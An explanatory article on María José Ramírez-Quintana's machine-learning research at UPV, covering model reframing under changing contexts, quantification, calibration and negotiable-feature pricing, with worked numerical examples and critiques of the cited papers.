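# María José Ramírez-Quintana on adapting and reusing machine learning models when conditions change

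## Her work and the problem of a changed context

María José Ramírez-Quintana is a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) in Spain. She works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program builds a model from past examples (training) so that people can apply it to new cases (deployment). A company or hospital rarely uses a model in exactly the conditions that produced its training data, so a model that scored well on old cases may do badly on new ones. Much of her research concerns how to keep using a model when conditions change. Almost all of this work is joint, and her collaborators include colleagues in Valencia, Bristol and Strasbourg.

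According to VRAIN (2026), UPV's artificial intelligence institute, she has a physics degree and a later doctorate in computer science, and is a *profesora titular*, a permanent rank below full professor. VRAIN's *Leadership Team* lists her as Secretary General, responsible for the institute's governance and the coordination of its activities. She belongs to a research group called Extensions of Logic Programming (ELP), which dates from 1989, and to a smaller team within it, DMIP. DMIP says it began in 1997 to extend inductive logic programming, a technique for learning logical rules from examples, to other declarative programming languages. Its initials now stand for "Data, Machines, Intelligence & People", and she says it works mostly on evaluating machine learning and AI systems. Searches of news coverage and of Spanish and Valencian sources found no public statement by her on AI safety,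 risk or regulation.

With José Hernández-Orallo and César Ferri, also members of DMIP, she wrote *Introducción a la minería de datos* (2004), a 656-page Spanish textbook on data mining, the extraction of useful patterns from large stores of data. Pearson reprinted it in 2005 and 2008. The ELP group also does data mining for companies. In its description of this service, VRAIN argues that a client often has to judge a model together with the setting where it will be used, including what the model's errors cost and how the environment changes. VRAIN says commercial tools leave this setting out of their evaluation.

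### When an accurate model goes wrong

*Reframing in context* (2016), by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Usó and colleagues, gives a very simple example of the problem. In one city most people buy an ice cream once the temperature passes 18 °C, while in another they wait until 25 °C. A model trained on the first city's sales learns the 18-degree rule, which works there. In the second city it predicts sales on every day between 18 and 25 °C, and it is wrong on most of those days.

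Developers normally hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it, but this would not have caught the error, because data held back from the first city reflect the same 18-degree habit. The error is also regular, so anyone who knows about the seven-degree gap can subtract 7 from each temperature in the second city before giving it to the model, and the old rule works again.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the conditions in which someone uses a model its operating context, and they write it as one or more parameters, with the symbol θ. The parameters summarise information from outside the data that affects how the data are distributed or represented, how good they are, what the outcomes are worth, or what the task is. For a sales forecast the context might be a place and a temperature, such as (Bristol, 15) or (Paris, 25). It can also be a single number. In a yes-or-no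 decision one useful number is the cost proportion,

c = c_FN / (c_FN + c_FP),

where c_FN is the cost of missing a true positive and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. If missing an illness is nine times as costly as a needless follow-up, c is 0.9. If the two errors cost the same, c is 0.5. The patients and the model may be identical in both situations, and yet a doctor should treat a borderline result differently.

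*Reframing in context* sorts changes of context into five kinds but does not present the list as complete. One event can fall under several kinds.

| What changes | Example | What a parameter can record |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | The model meets a different mix of cases | The distribution of an input or of the outcome |
| Costs | Underestimating demand becomes dearer than overestimating it | The cost proportion, or a full table of error costs |
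| Data quality | A failing sensor makes the readings noisier | The degree of noise, or which inputs are missing |
| Representation | A forecaster of sales by city must now work by country | The level of detail, or the set of inputs |
| Task | A model that predicts an amount must now say only whether the amount passes a limit | The limit |

Researchers have a separate literature on changes in the data distribution, under the name dataset shift, and they usually divide it three ways:

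- Covariate shift: the inputs occur with different frequencies, but the same input still leads to the same outcome with the same probability.
- Prior probability shift: the share of each outcome changes, but the cases within each outcome look as they did before.
- Concept drift: the same input now leads to a different outcome, or to the same outcome with a different probability.

By these definitions the ice-cream case is concept drift, since a day at 20 °C brings more sales in one city than in the other. *Context-Aware Analytics in MOM Applications* (2014), a paper on manufacturing software, describes a manufacturer that trains a model to predict, when a delivery of aluminium arrives, whether it will end up in a defective product. The factory then replaces its welding robot with one that tolerates deviations in the material much better, and the defects stop. The old model would still predict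 defects for metal that now makes good products. Measurements of the aluminium could not reveal the change. Somebody has to know about the robot, or wait for the finished products and compare them with the predictions.

This is why Hernández-Orallo and colleagues spend some time on how a user finds out what the context is. Sometimes it comes ready-made, as when a client states what each error costs. Otherwise the user has to estimate it, often from a small set of new cases with known outcomes. Suppose positives made up a share p of the training data and a sample from deployment gives a share p′. The authors describe the new context relative to the old one by the quantity

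(1 − p)p′ / [(1 − p)p′ + p(1 − p′)].

With p = 0.2 and p′ = 0.5, the result is 0.8. If the share has not changed, the result is 0.5 for any p, so how far the result is above or below 0.5 shows the size and direction of the shift. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of p′, and the error will carry over into any adjustment based on it.

### Retraining, revising and reframing

The easiest response to a new context is to ignore it and use the model unchanged. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat this as the baseline that any other method has to beat. They call it "surprisingly common", noting that people often use classifiers, models that sort cases into classes, without asking whether the classes occur in the same proportions as before. This does no harm where the context makes no difference to the right answer, but performance falls where it does.

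A slightly more advanced approach is to give the model the context as an extra input. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, could then have a different branch for each city. This works only if the training data cover a wide range of contexts. It also suits some contexts badly, such as the cost of an error, which few developers would enter as though it were a fact about the patient.

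Retraining means building a new model for the new context. In the ice-cream case, someone records a season of sales in the second city and starts again. This can work well when there are plenty of data with known outcomes, but a newly opened shop has none, and in many applications the outcomes arrive late or never. The alternative is to learn again from the original training data with the new context in mind. This works with any type of model, but it fails if the data have been lost, are too large for the device on which the model runs, or never existed because experts wrote the model by hand. Even with the data, a user who meets a new context every day may lack the computing resources to retrain each time.

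Revision keeps the model and changes only the part that no longer fits. After enough wrong predictions in the second city, someone changes the 18 in the rule to 25. This requires a way to notice that the new cases contradict the model, and a judgement that the contradiction is serious enough to act on. In 2016, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues considered rules and linear models easier to revise than neural networks. Engineers now routinely fine-tune large neural networks, which means continuing their training on a modest set of new examples, so these models are easier to revise than they were. A change to one rule is still far easier to inspect than a change spread across millions of weights.

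Revision has a second difficulty that better tools do not remove. When only the costs change, what the model has learned about the world is still as accurate as before. A patient with a 30% chance of illness still has a 30% chance after the price of a follow-up test doubles. The doctor's decision based on that 30% should change, but altering the model would be a mistake.

Reframing starts from that observation. Before training the model, the developer plans for the contexts in which it may be used. The developer also prepares a procedure, such as subtracting seven degrees, that adapts the model's inputs, outputs or structure to each context without retraining. Reframing usually requires a versatile model, one that gives richer output than a single task needs, such as a probability instead of a yes or no. The user applies the procedure in every context, changed or not, so nobody has to decide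 whether a change is large enough to matter.

Reframing can avoid retraining's need for a large new dataset, but somebody must have foreseen the type of change and found a way to express it in parameters, and must be able to learn their values when the model is used. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that this is sometimes impossible, and that a suitable versatile model may be hard to design. They add that a developer may prepare for one range of contexts and then meet another.

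Fraud detection illustrates these limits. Martínez-Plumed, Contreras-Ochando and colleagues, including Ramírez-Quintana, point out in *Context Aware Standard Process for Data Mining* (2017) that criminals keep inventing new types of fraud. No list of parameters drawn up in advance will cover them all. The researchers hope, more modestly, that careful analysis at the start can produce detectors that catch some new types and are easy to update for the rest. In effect, the detectors would be reframed for foreseeable changes and revised for the others.

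Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that reframing, where it is possible, "appears to be the most efficient approach", because the developer trains once and reuses the model many times. This is plausible, but they support it with examples from earlier work, not with an experiment that compares the three responses on the same problems. They also don't count the effort of working out the parameters and building a versatile model, and they leave to future research a measure that would include the effort of both retraining and reframing. For a context that changes once in five years, retraining may well take less effort. The argument for reframing is strongest where contexts change often and in a known way, as error costs do.

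The paper acknowledges that the idea was not wholly new either. Researchers who study unequal error costs had long adjusted the outputs of a finished model, mostly in yes-or-no classification. The paper's contribution was to treat this practice as one case of a more general approach and to look for other places where it would work. Reframing differs from transfer learning, a larger neighbouring field, mainly in timing. Transfer learning uses knowledge from an old task to help build a model for a new one, usually once the new task has turned up, whereas reframing keeps the old model and involves planning beforehand.

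### The REFRAME project and who wrote what

Much of this work came out of the European project REFRAME ("Rethinking the Essence, Flexibility and Reusability of Advanced Model Exploitation"). According to *REFRAME*, the project record from the British research funder UKRI, it started in 2013 under CHIST-ERA, a scheme for joint European computing research in which each country's research council paid for its own partner. The University of Bristol led the project, and UPV was the Spanish partner. The record names the French partner as the Institute of Genetics and Molecular and Cellular Biology, but *Reframing in context* lists its French authors at ICube, a laboratory of the Université de Strasbourg.

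The project organised workshops on learning in multiple contexts at the main European conference on machine learning and data mining, in Nancy in 2014 and in Porto in 2015. The Porto conference also hosted a contest, MoReBikeS, built on records from 275 bicycle-rental stations in Valencia. In the contest's scenario, 200 of the stations had been running for more than two years and 75 had been open for a month. Entrants received models trained on the old stations and a little data from the new ones, and had to predict how many bikes each new station would have three hours later. Good predictions would let the rental company move bikes before a station ran empty or filled up.

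The organisers wanted to encourage people to reuse models instead of training a new one at every change. But when Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the contest as their worked example, they advise both combining models and retraining on groups of similar stations. In a realistic problem, the three responses seem to work together more often than they compete.

Ramírez-Quintana co-wrote the 2017 paper with seven others. It repeats the five kinds of change and the choice between three responses, and builds them into CASP-DM, a step-by-step guide to running a data mining project. She did not co-write *Reframing in context*, which defines reframing and sets out the five kinds. Its seven authors are Hernández-Orallo and Adolfo Martínez-Usó of UPV, Ricardo Prudêncio of Recife in Brazil, Meelis Kull and Peter Flach of Bristol, and Chowdhury Farhan Ahmed and Nicolas Lachiche of Strasbourg.

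She has also studied particular kinds of change. According to *Publications*, the DMIP team's own list, she co-authored a paper at the 2014 workshop on choosing between models when the level of noise is known, which is a change in data quality. At the 2015 workshop she had two more, on reusing models when the number of categories varies and on classes whose hierarchy changes over time. A 2016 journal article with Hernández-Orallo, Ferri, Lachiche and Martínez-Usó covers a change of task, from predicting a number to predicting a yes or no. Another, from 2014, is about quantification, which means estimating totals or shares for a whole dataset rather than making a prediction for each case.

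Her interest in the subject predates the project. In 2006 she, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Ricardo Blanco-Vega published a method for adapting a classifier to new costs without access to its training data. The method generates artificial cases and trains a second model on them, taking the new costs into account. Ten years later, *Reframing in context* cited this approach as related to reframing but excluded it from the definition because it trains another model for every context.

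## Adjusting a trained model to a new context

A client can often say how serious each kind of error is. It is harder to find out what share of new cases are positive, because their outcomes aren't known yet. Suppose a hospital trains a model to estimate each patient's probability of having an illness, using records in which half the patients were ill. A clinic then uses the model on its own patients. The clinic has a score for every patient but no diagnoses, and it needs to know what share of its patients are ill before it can interpret the scores properly.

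### Estimating the share of positives

The computer scientist George Forman named this task quantification in a series of papers between 2005 and 2008. The obvious method, classifying every case and counting the positives, can give the wrong total even with a fairly good classifier. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. If half the patients are ill, it flags 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of them, which is correct because the misses and false alarms cancel out. If only 20% are ill, it flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Forman's correction subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (0.32 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2, the true share.

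Counting predicted positives treats a patient with a 51% probability of being positive the same as one with a 99% probability. Ramírez-Quintana and three UPV colleagues thought that using the probabilities might give better estimates. Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2010) note in *Quantification via Probability Estimators* that earlier researchers had ruled out this approach without much analysis. The simplest version estimates the share of positives by averaging all the probabilities.

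That average is also wrong when the share has changed. Each score reflects how common the illness was among similar patients in the training data, where half of everyone was ill. Suppose ill patients there scored 0.7 on average and healthy ones 0.3. At a clinic where 20% are ill, the average score will be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. This lies between the true share and the old one, so the clinic would think it had nearly twice as many ill patients as it does. The 2010 paper therefore rescales the average:

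estimated share = (m − m₋) / (m₊ − m₋),

where m is the average score in the new data, and m₊ and m₋ are the average scores of positives and negatives in the training data. The clinic gets (0.38 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2. The algebra is the same as Forman's, with average scores in place of error rates. It has the same weakness too, since dividing by a small difference magnifies chance errors. If the clinic's average happened to come out at 0.40, the estimate would be 0.25. With a gap of only 0.1 between ill and healthy patients, the same slip of 0.02 would move the estimate by 0.2.

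The 2010 paper's abstract says the method performs "reasonably well". In *Aggregative quantification for regression*, the same four researchers (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2014) describe those results more strongly, as a significant improvement over Forman's methods. This is the team's judgement of its own experiments, but other researchers did take up the methods. Teaching slides from AEPIA (2025), the Spanish association for artificial intelligence, include the plain average and warn that it has the same biases as counting.

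The rescaling is exact, apart from chance variation, under prior probability shift, when only the share of ill patients has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that Forman's version works in this case because error rates measured on the old data still hold on the new. That assumption is plausible for many illnesses, since the illness produces the symptoms. But if the clinic starts seeing people earlier, with milder symptoms, its ill patients might average 0.5 instead of 0.7. The overall average would then drop to 0.34, and the formula would give a share of 0.1, half the true figure. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) calls both Forman's adjustment and the adjusted average inappropriate in situations like this, where training error rates do not represent the new population.

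The rescaling can even make a good estimate worse. Under covariate shift, the clinic has a different mix of patients, but 60% of those with a score of 0.6 are still ill. If the scores are accurate, the plain average of 0.38 is then correct and the rescaled estimate of 0.2 is wrong. An average of 0.38 could arise under either kind of shift, so the clinic needs some confirmed diagnoses or a good reason to assume one kind. The 2014 paper calls both kinds distribution shift and assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. That assumption fits covariate shift, but the 2010 formula requires prior probability shift.

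The 2014 paper is mainly about quantification for numbers, such as estimating how many low-weight births a hospital should expect next month. In its partly fictional example, a model trained on babies averaging 2.50 kg is applied to a new group averaging 3.39 kg. The model's predictions average 2.98 kg, which is too low, and they are also bunched too closely together. Developers usually train such models to minimise squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, so the predictions for uncertain cases end up near the overall average. As a result, 93% of the raw predictions fall between 2.5 and 3.5 kg, compared with 48% of the actual births.

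The team first tried to carry over Forman's single correction for the whole dataset, with poor results. It then divided the training data into bands and corrected the predictions in each band by the errors found there. In the birth example, this moved the estimated mean to 3.52 kg and reduced the error from 0.41 kg to 0.13 kg. The estimated share between 2.5 and 3.5 kg depended heavily on how the team then spread out the predictions. It was 21% in one version and 45% in another, which assumed a bell-shaped distribution. A good estimate of the average therefore does not guarantee a good estimate of the share within a given range, which a hospital needs to plan for difficult births.

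### From the share to a decision

Once the clinic has its estimate of 0.2, it can correct each patient's score. The odds of illness in the training data were 0.5 to 0.5, or 1. In the clinic they are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, so the clinic multiplies the odds in every prediction by 0.25. A score of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Multiplying by 0.25 gives 0.375, and converting back to a probability gives 0.375 / 1.375, or about 0.27.

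The rescaled average used to estimate the share works with any score whose averages for ill and healthy patients carry over to the new data. The odds calculation also requires the original scores to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the training population's patients with a score of 0.6 really were ill. Many classifiers rank patients well but give probabilities that are too extreme or too moderate, so the adjusted odds will be wrong even if the adjustment factor is right. A common remedy is to group past cases by score and replace each score with the share of positives in its group. DMIP lists several papers on calibration by Ramírez-Quintana with Antonio Bella, Ferri and Hernández-Orallo, including a 2009 generalisation of this grouping method. Bella's doctoral thesis, *Model integration in data mining*, adds that when several models contribute to one decision, the combination will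 be biased unless their probabilities are realistic.

The costs come in last. If a patient's probability of illness is q, failing to flag the patient has an expected cost of q × c_FN, and flagging has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_FP. Flagging is cheaper when

q > c_FP / (c_FN + c_FP) = 1 − c,

where c is the cost proportion. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, c is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.2, so the clinic should still flag the patient at 0.27. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5 and it should not. With the uncorrected score of 0.6, the clinic would have flagged the patient in both situations.

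In its simulations, *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) estimates the new class share by three methods, then sets the threshold that would be best if the estimate were right and only the shares had changed. An error in the estimate therefore carries over to the threshold. A clinic that estimated its share at 0.1, as in the case of the milder symptoms, would turn the score of 0.6 into 0.14. It would then send the patient home even if it counted a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm.

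### Changing the outputs, the inputs or the structure

In all of this the clinic changes only the model's outputs, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call output reframing. They say its advantages are that earlier checks on the model remain valid and that the user doesn't need to know whether the model is a decision tree or a neural network. The same approach lets a user decide when to withhold a prediction. If a wrong answer becomes worse than no answer, the user can pass more of the uncertain cases to a person without retraining the model.

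Output reframing also works for models that predict amounts. Suppose a bakery loses more when it bakes too few loaves than when it bakes too many. With y as the true demand and ŷ as the forecast, *Reframing in context* describes the loss with one parameter, α, between 0 and 1:

- 2α(y − ŷ) when the forecast is too low;
- 2(1 − α)(ŷ − y) when it is too high.

At α = 0.75, each missing loaf costs 1.5 and each surplus loaf 0.5. Suppose that on five past days demand differed from the forecast by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 loaves. The forecasts are right on average, yet their total loss is 12. Adding two loaves to every forecast cuts the loss to 9, but adding four raises it to 10. In general, the best constant to add is the point at or below which a share α of past errors lies. When costs change, the bakery keeps the same model and uses a different point as the constant. A single constant works less well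 if forecasts are much less certain on some days than on others, because uncertain days need a bigger margin. If the model also predicted its own uncertainty, the bakery could set a different margin each day.

Input reframing changes the data before they reach the model, for example by subtracting seven degrees in the ice-cream case. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe an alternative that does not need the seven-degree figure. The developer replaces each temperature with its rank among local days, and the model learns a rule such as "people buy when it is hotter than on 90% of days". This rule adapts by itself to a warmer city if customers there respond to how unusual the temperature is for the place. If they respond to the actual temperature, the ranking removes information the model needs.

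Another kind of input reframing leaves some inputs out. In medicine an input may be an expensive test, which is worth buying only if it prevents enough costly errors. Maguedong-Djoumessi and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Test cost and misclassification cost trade-off using reframing*, train a model once with every input, then blank out some inputs when they use it, to find the combination with the lowest total cost of tests and errors. On a set of diabetes records with eight inputs, they tried all 256 combinations. More inputs generally gave better accuracy, but some models did best with several missing, in one case six of the eight. This may be partly luck, since the best of 256 results on one test set tends to look better than it is. The number of combinations also doubles with every added input and passes a million at 20, so they devised shortcuts that check far fewer.

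Structural reframing adjusts the model's internal parts for each context. One example in *Reframing in context* is fraud detection for several banks whose customers and transaction rules differ. A method called STRUT, developed by other researchers, starts from a general decision tree and keeps its questions in the same order, but recalculates the numbers in them for each bank. A question about whether a payment exceeds €1,000 might become one about €300. This differs from revision because the general tree stays unchanged, and each bank's version is derived from it by the same procedure. The drawbacks are that the earlier validation no longer applies to the altered trees, and that a bank needs some confirmed cases of fraud to set the new numbers.

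### One prediction, many cutoffs

Ramírez-Quintana's most direct comparison of reframing with retraining concerns a change of task. *Binarised Regression Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, Ferri and colleagues, 2015; in print 2016) starts with the example of an estate agent whose model predicts the largest mortgage each customer can get. When a house comes up for sale, the agent only wants to know which customers can afford it. Every house has its own price, so the cutoff between yes and no keeps changing.

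The agent can reframe by comparing each predicted mortgage with the price of the house. Or the agent can retrain, by relabelling the old records as "could afford this price" or "could not" for every house and training a new classifier on them. With reframing, the agent trains one model on the full amounts and can then discard the data, which makes it seem better at first. But with retraining, each classifier is trained specifically on the one distinction that matters for that house.

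A numeric model can predict amounts poorly and still classify cases well as above or below a cutoff, because an error matters only when the cutoff falls between the true value and the prediction. In a small example from the paper, six cases have true values of 3, 5, 6, 8, 11 and 12, and the model predicts 9, 4, 7, 10, 16 and 13. Two of the predictions are badly off, but at a cutoff of 10.5 the model puts all six cases on the correct side. At 8.5, it wrongly puts the first and fourth cases above the cutoff.

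For the house example, the researchers used half the data for training and half for testing, and compared five regression methods with three classification methods. The best method changed with the price. In theory the agent could use the best model at each price, but the researchers found it hard to tell from the training data at which prices to switch.

They then compared the two approaches on 20 datasets. In eleven of them, the cutoffs either followed the distribution of the outcomes or were spread evenly over a narrow range, as with a legal noise limit that differs from place to place. They concluded that neither approach is clearly better, except when there is little training data. This result is more cautious than the general case for reframing would suggest. The agent still has a practical reason to reframe when data are plentiful, because if accuracy is about the same, one model is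 easier to maintain than a new one for every house. But somebody who already has a good system for retraining should not expect better predictions from giving it up.

### New categories and new places

The classes a model has to predict sometimes change after training. Ramírez-Quintana worked on this problem with Ferri, Kull, Martínez-Usó and Flach in the 2015 workshop paper on changing class hierarchies. According to DMIP, she returned to it in 2018 in a paper with Daniel Silva-Palacios and Ferri on adapting hierarchical classifiers.

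Merging two classes is easy if the model outputs probabilities. Suppose it gives a vehicle a 45% chance of being a van, 30% a saloon and 25% an estate car. If the user no longer needs to distinguish saloons from estates, their probabilities add up to 55% for "car", and the best answer changes from van to car. If the model had output only its top answer, "van", the user could not have worked out that "car" was more likely.

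Splitting a class is harder. If the user now needs to separate electric vans from diesel ones, rearranging the old model's outputs won't work, because the model was never trained on examples labelled that way. A hierarchical model that first separates vans from cars and then identifies finer types needs new training only in the branch for vans.

A new place can raise the same question of how much old knowledge will carry over, as it did for the new bicycle stations in the MoReBikeS contest. *Model Reuse with Bike rental Station data (Preamble)* (Kull, Lachiche and Martínez-Usó, 2015), which Ramírez-Quintana did not co-write, notes that most earlier machine learning contests had supplied only data. MoReBikeS also supplied models from the old stations. An entrant could test these on a new station's single month of records and keep those that predicted it best, but a model that fits one month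 may fail when the weather or the university term changes. The contest is a realistic test of whether people can use old models. It is weaker evidence that reuse beats retraining than the comparison on 20 datasets, because contest entries differ in many ways at once and an entry may rank high for reasons that have little to do with the borrowed models.

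## Negotiable features: choosing an input to get a better result

The estate agent in the mortgage example takes the price of each house as given and asks which customers can afford it. An agent who can lower the price must also decide what price to set. A model that predicts whether a customer will buy can help if price is one of its inputs, because the agent can try different prices and see how the prediction changes.

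Ramírez-Quintana studied this problem with Bella, Ferri and Hernández-Orallo, her co-authors on quantification. They call an input like the price a negotiable feature. In a model f(x, p), x is everything fixed about the customer and the product, and p is the price. The price is negotiable if the seller can still choose p when using the model, and if f(x, p) changes with p. A customer's age isn't negotiable, even if it affects the sale, because the seller can't change it. Warranties, bonuses, delivery times and medicine doses can also be negotiable features.

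### Eight kinds of problem

In a prescription problem, somebody uses a model's predictions to decide what to do, such as which product to offer to which customer. *Negotiation with Price-dependent Probability Models* (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2009) sorts a seller's prescription problems into eight cases by the number of products, the number of customers and whether the price is fixed. The paper appeared in *Proceedings of CAEPIA 2009 Workshop on Agreement Technologies* (Esteva, Fernández and Giret, 2009), a collection on software that can reach agreements.

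| Products and customers | Fixed price | Negotiable price |
|---|---|---|
| One product, one customer | Make the offer; there is nothing else to decide | Choose a price from the customer's curve |
| One product, many customers | Rank the customers and stop at a cutoff | Compare one curve per customer |
| Many products, one customer | Rank the products | Compare one curve per product |
| Many products, many customers | Set the cutoffs for all products jointly | Compare one curve for every pair |

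With a fixed price and one product, the problem is an ordinary mailing campaign. The shop ranks its customers by their chance of buying. If a letter costs €1 and a sale earns €20, it is worth writing to anyone whose chance is above 5%.

This cutoff can be wrong when there are limits on what the shop can sell. Say it has ten units in stock, 100 customers with a 10% chance of buying and another 200 with a 6% chance. All 300 are above the cutoff, but letters to the first 100 should sell about ten units alone, so most of the €200 spent on writing to the others would be wasted. A few extra letters might still be worth sending, because the first 100 customers might buy only seven units. The calculation gets harder with several products and customers who will buy only one of them.

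The same four researchers studied this case in a 2007 paper on mailing campaigns. As Bella and colleagues summarise it, using the best cutoff for each product does not normally give the best overall profit. The 2007 paper tried two remedies. One merged the customer lists for the different products, keeping each product's own cutoff. The other used the predicted probabilities to simulate many campaigns, then looked for the cutoffs that earned the most on average. Simulation gave better results than the more classical analytical methods. It needs calibrated probabilities, since a model that overstates every customer's interest will produce simulated campaigns with too many sales. Bella Sanjuán's 2008 master's thesis, *An Evaluation of Calibration Methods for Data Mining Models in Simulation Problems*, took up this requirement.

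The 2009 paper's example of the conflict between local and overall profit does not work. It has two products and two customers, each of whom can buy only one product. Selling to customer 1 would earn an expected €80 for product 1 or €112 for product 2, and selling to customer 2 would earn €27 or €52. The paper recommends giving up the €112 offer and selling product 1 to customer 1 and product 2 to customer 2. That earns 80 + 52 = €132, but the opposite pairing earns 112 + 27 = €139. If selling product 2 to customer 2 earned €65 instead, the recommended pairing would earn €145 and the example would show the conflict.

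### From a prediction to a price

Bella and colleagues assume that each customer has a maximum price and will buy at or below it. A seller who knew this maximum would ask for exactly that amount. Since the seller doesn't know it, the model has to produce a curve showing the probability of a sale at each price. The curve slopes down gradually because the seller is unsure of the maximum, even though the customer may be quite sure.

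The 2011 journal article *Using negotiable features for prescription problems*, by the same four researchers (listed under their full surnames as Bella Sanjuán, Ferri Ramírez and colleagues), uses the term model inversion for two ways to get such a curve. The first keeps the original model, which predicts whether the customer will buy. The seller enters the same customer and product repeatedly, changing only the price, and records the probability each time. The second changes the model's task from predicting yes or no to predicting an amount, the highest price the customer would accept. This second method requires the outcome to move in one direction as the feature changes. If a very low price made customers suspicious and less likely to buy, a single highest acceptable price would no longer describe them.

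A single predicted limit is not yet a curve. In the team's early experiments with one product and one customer, the best results came from treating the limit as normally distributed, in a bell shape around the prediction. The probability of a sale at price p is then

P(p) = 1 − Φ((p − μ) / σ),

where μ is the predicted limit, σ is the spread of the bell curve and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The expected profit is p × P(p).

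The paper's example is a customer for a flat, with μ = €200,000 and σ = €20,000.

| Price asked | Probability of a sale | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| €150,000 | 99% | €149,000 |
| €168,000 | 95% | €159,000 |
| €180,000 | 84% | €151,000 |
| €200,000 | 50% | €100,000 |
| €220,000 | 16% | €35,000 |

If the agent can make only one offer, the best price is about €168,000. This is well below the predicted limit of €200,000, because at that price the agent has an even chance of selling nothing.

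"Profit" here means the money the seller receives, because the paper leaves out fixed and variable costs except in mailing campaigns. Measuring profit this way makes a refusal look worse than it is, since an agent who fails to sell still has the flat. If the agent could always sell it to someone else for €150,000, only the amount above €150,000 would be a gain, and the best price would rise to about €190,000. Anyone using the method for a real sale would need to subtract this fallback value first.

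The choice of σ causes a smaller problem. The researchers set it to the model's mean absolute error, the average size of its errors. But the formula needs the standard deviation, which is about 1.25 times as large when errors are normally distributed, so the curve is too steep. If the mean absolute error is €20,000, σ should be about €25,000, and the chance of a sale at €168,000 falls from 95% to 90%. The best offer moves only to about €164,000, and the agent loses less than €1,000 in expected profit by asking €168,000 instead. But the agent would expect about €159,000 from the €168,000 offer, when the better estimate is €151,000.

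Bella and colleagues also question the symmetry of the bell curve. They suggest that it should often be wider below the mean than above it, because people sometimes buy something they don't need when it is cheap. They show an example of a lopsided curve but do not test one.

### Making several offers

If the customer refuses, the agent can come back with a lower price. The refusal is also informative, because it rules out every limit at or above the price the agent asked. After a refusal at price r, the new probability of a sale at any lower price p is

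(P(p) − P(r)) / (1 − P(r)),

and at r or above it is zero.

The team's simplest strategy, Best Local Expected Profit (BLEP), is to make the offer with the highest expected profit, update the curve if it is refused, and repeat. For the flat, the first offer would be €168,000 and the second about €144,000. The expected profit with two offers is about €166,000, only about €7,000 more than with one.

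BLEP ignores the second chance when it sets the first price. Maximum Global Optimisation (MGO) chooses all the offers together to maximise the expected profit of the whole series. For the flat, it would start at about €192,500 and keep about €158,000 as the fallback. The first price has about a 65% chance of being accepted, and the expected profit rises to roughly €177,500. An agent with a good fallback can ask for more at the start, so Bella and colleagues describe BLEP as very conservative.

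Both calculations assume that the customer answers each offer honestly and doesn't think ahead. A customer who knows that a refusal will bring a discount of more than €30,000 has a good reason to refuse a price they would otherwise accept. The refusal would then lower the model's estimate of the customer's limit, and the price would fall. The strategies are safest where customers don't expect a second offer, but regular customers would soon learn to expect one.

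### Several customers and one product

With several possible buyers, the agent must choose both a customer and a price. A single ranking of customers is not enough, because the order depends on the price. The 2009 paper gives an example of three customers for a flat, with predicted limits of €250,000, €220,000 and €200,000 and spreads of €30,000, €10,000 and €50,000. At €300,000, the first customer is the most likely to buy, followed by the third, whose limit is so uncertain that it could be that high. At €200,000, the second customer is the most likely to buy, with a 98% chance, and the third is the least likely, with a 50% chance.

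An agent who can make only one offer should make it to the second customer at about €200,000, for an expected profit of about €195,000. The first customer will probably pay more, but the best offer to that customer, about €206,000, is less likely to be accepted and has an expected profit of only €191,000.

The paper illustrates a longer negotiation with two customers. The first has a predicted limit of €400 with a spread of €100, and the second has a predicted limit of €300 with a spread of €200. Their real limits, which the seller doesn't know, are €100 and €150. BLEP makes six offers. The expected profits below come from applying the update formula to the two curves.

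| Offer | Customer | Price | Expected profit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | €309 | €253 | No |
| 2 | 1 | €214 | €177 | No |
| 3 | 2 | €276 | €151 | No |
| 4 | 1 | €149 | €120 | No |
| 5 | 1 | €101 | €78 | No |
| 6 | 2 | €150 | €75 | Yes |

The seller makes four of the six offers to the first customer because the model's prediction of that customer's limit is wrong but has high confidence. Its curve puts the chance of a limit as low as €100 at about one in 740. Each refusal lowers the estimate, but the second customer looks like the better prospect only after two refusals, and the seller returns to the first customer immediately after trying the second.

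A seller limited to four offers would sell nothing. Bella and colleagues therefore propose calculating the offers in advance and making them from highest to lowest price. In their example, the seller asks €309, €276, €214 and €150, and the second customer accepts the last offer. The sale happens only because they sort all six offers and use the top four. But they describe calculating as many offers as the seller can make, and the first four are €309, €214, €276 and €149. After sorting, the last of these is the €149 offer to the first customer, who refuses it. To make the sale, the seller would have to calculate more offers than it can make, and the paper gives no rule for how many.

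Negotiating over several products with one customer works the same way, with one curve per product. With many products and many customers, there is a curve for each pair, and the best point on each curve may not belong to the best overall plan. The 2009 paper leaves this case for later and says it will probably need simulation or evolutionary computation, which improves a set of trial solutions step by step. In his 2012 doctoral thesis, *Model integration in data mining*, Bella proposes a solution for each kind of problem and says that an exact best answer generally can't be found.

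All of these methods serve the seller. Bella and colleagues define an optimal agreement as one that is optimal for the seller, and they describe the aim as price discrimination through individual discounts and offers. They add that a buyer could use the same techniques against several sellers, but a company with thousands of past sales can fit such curves far more easily than someone who buys only one flat in their life.

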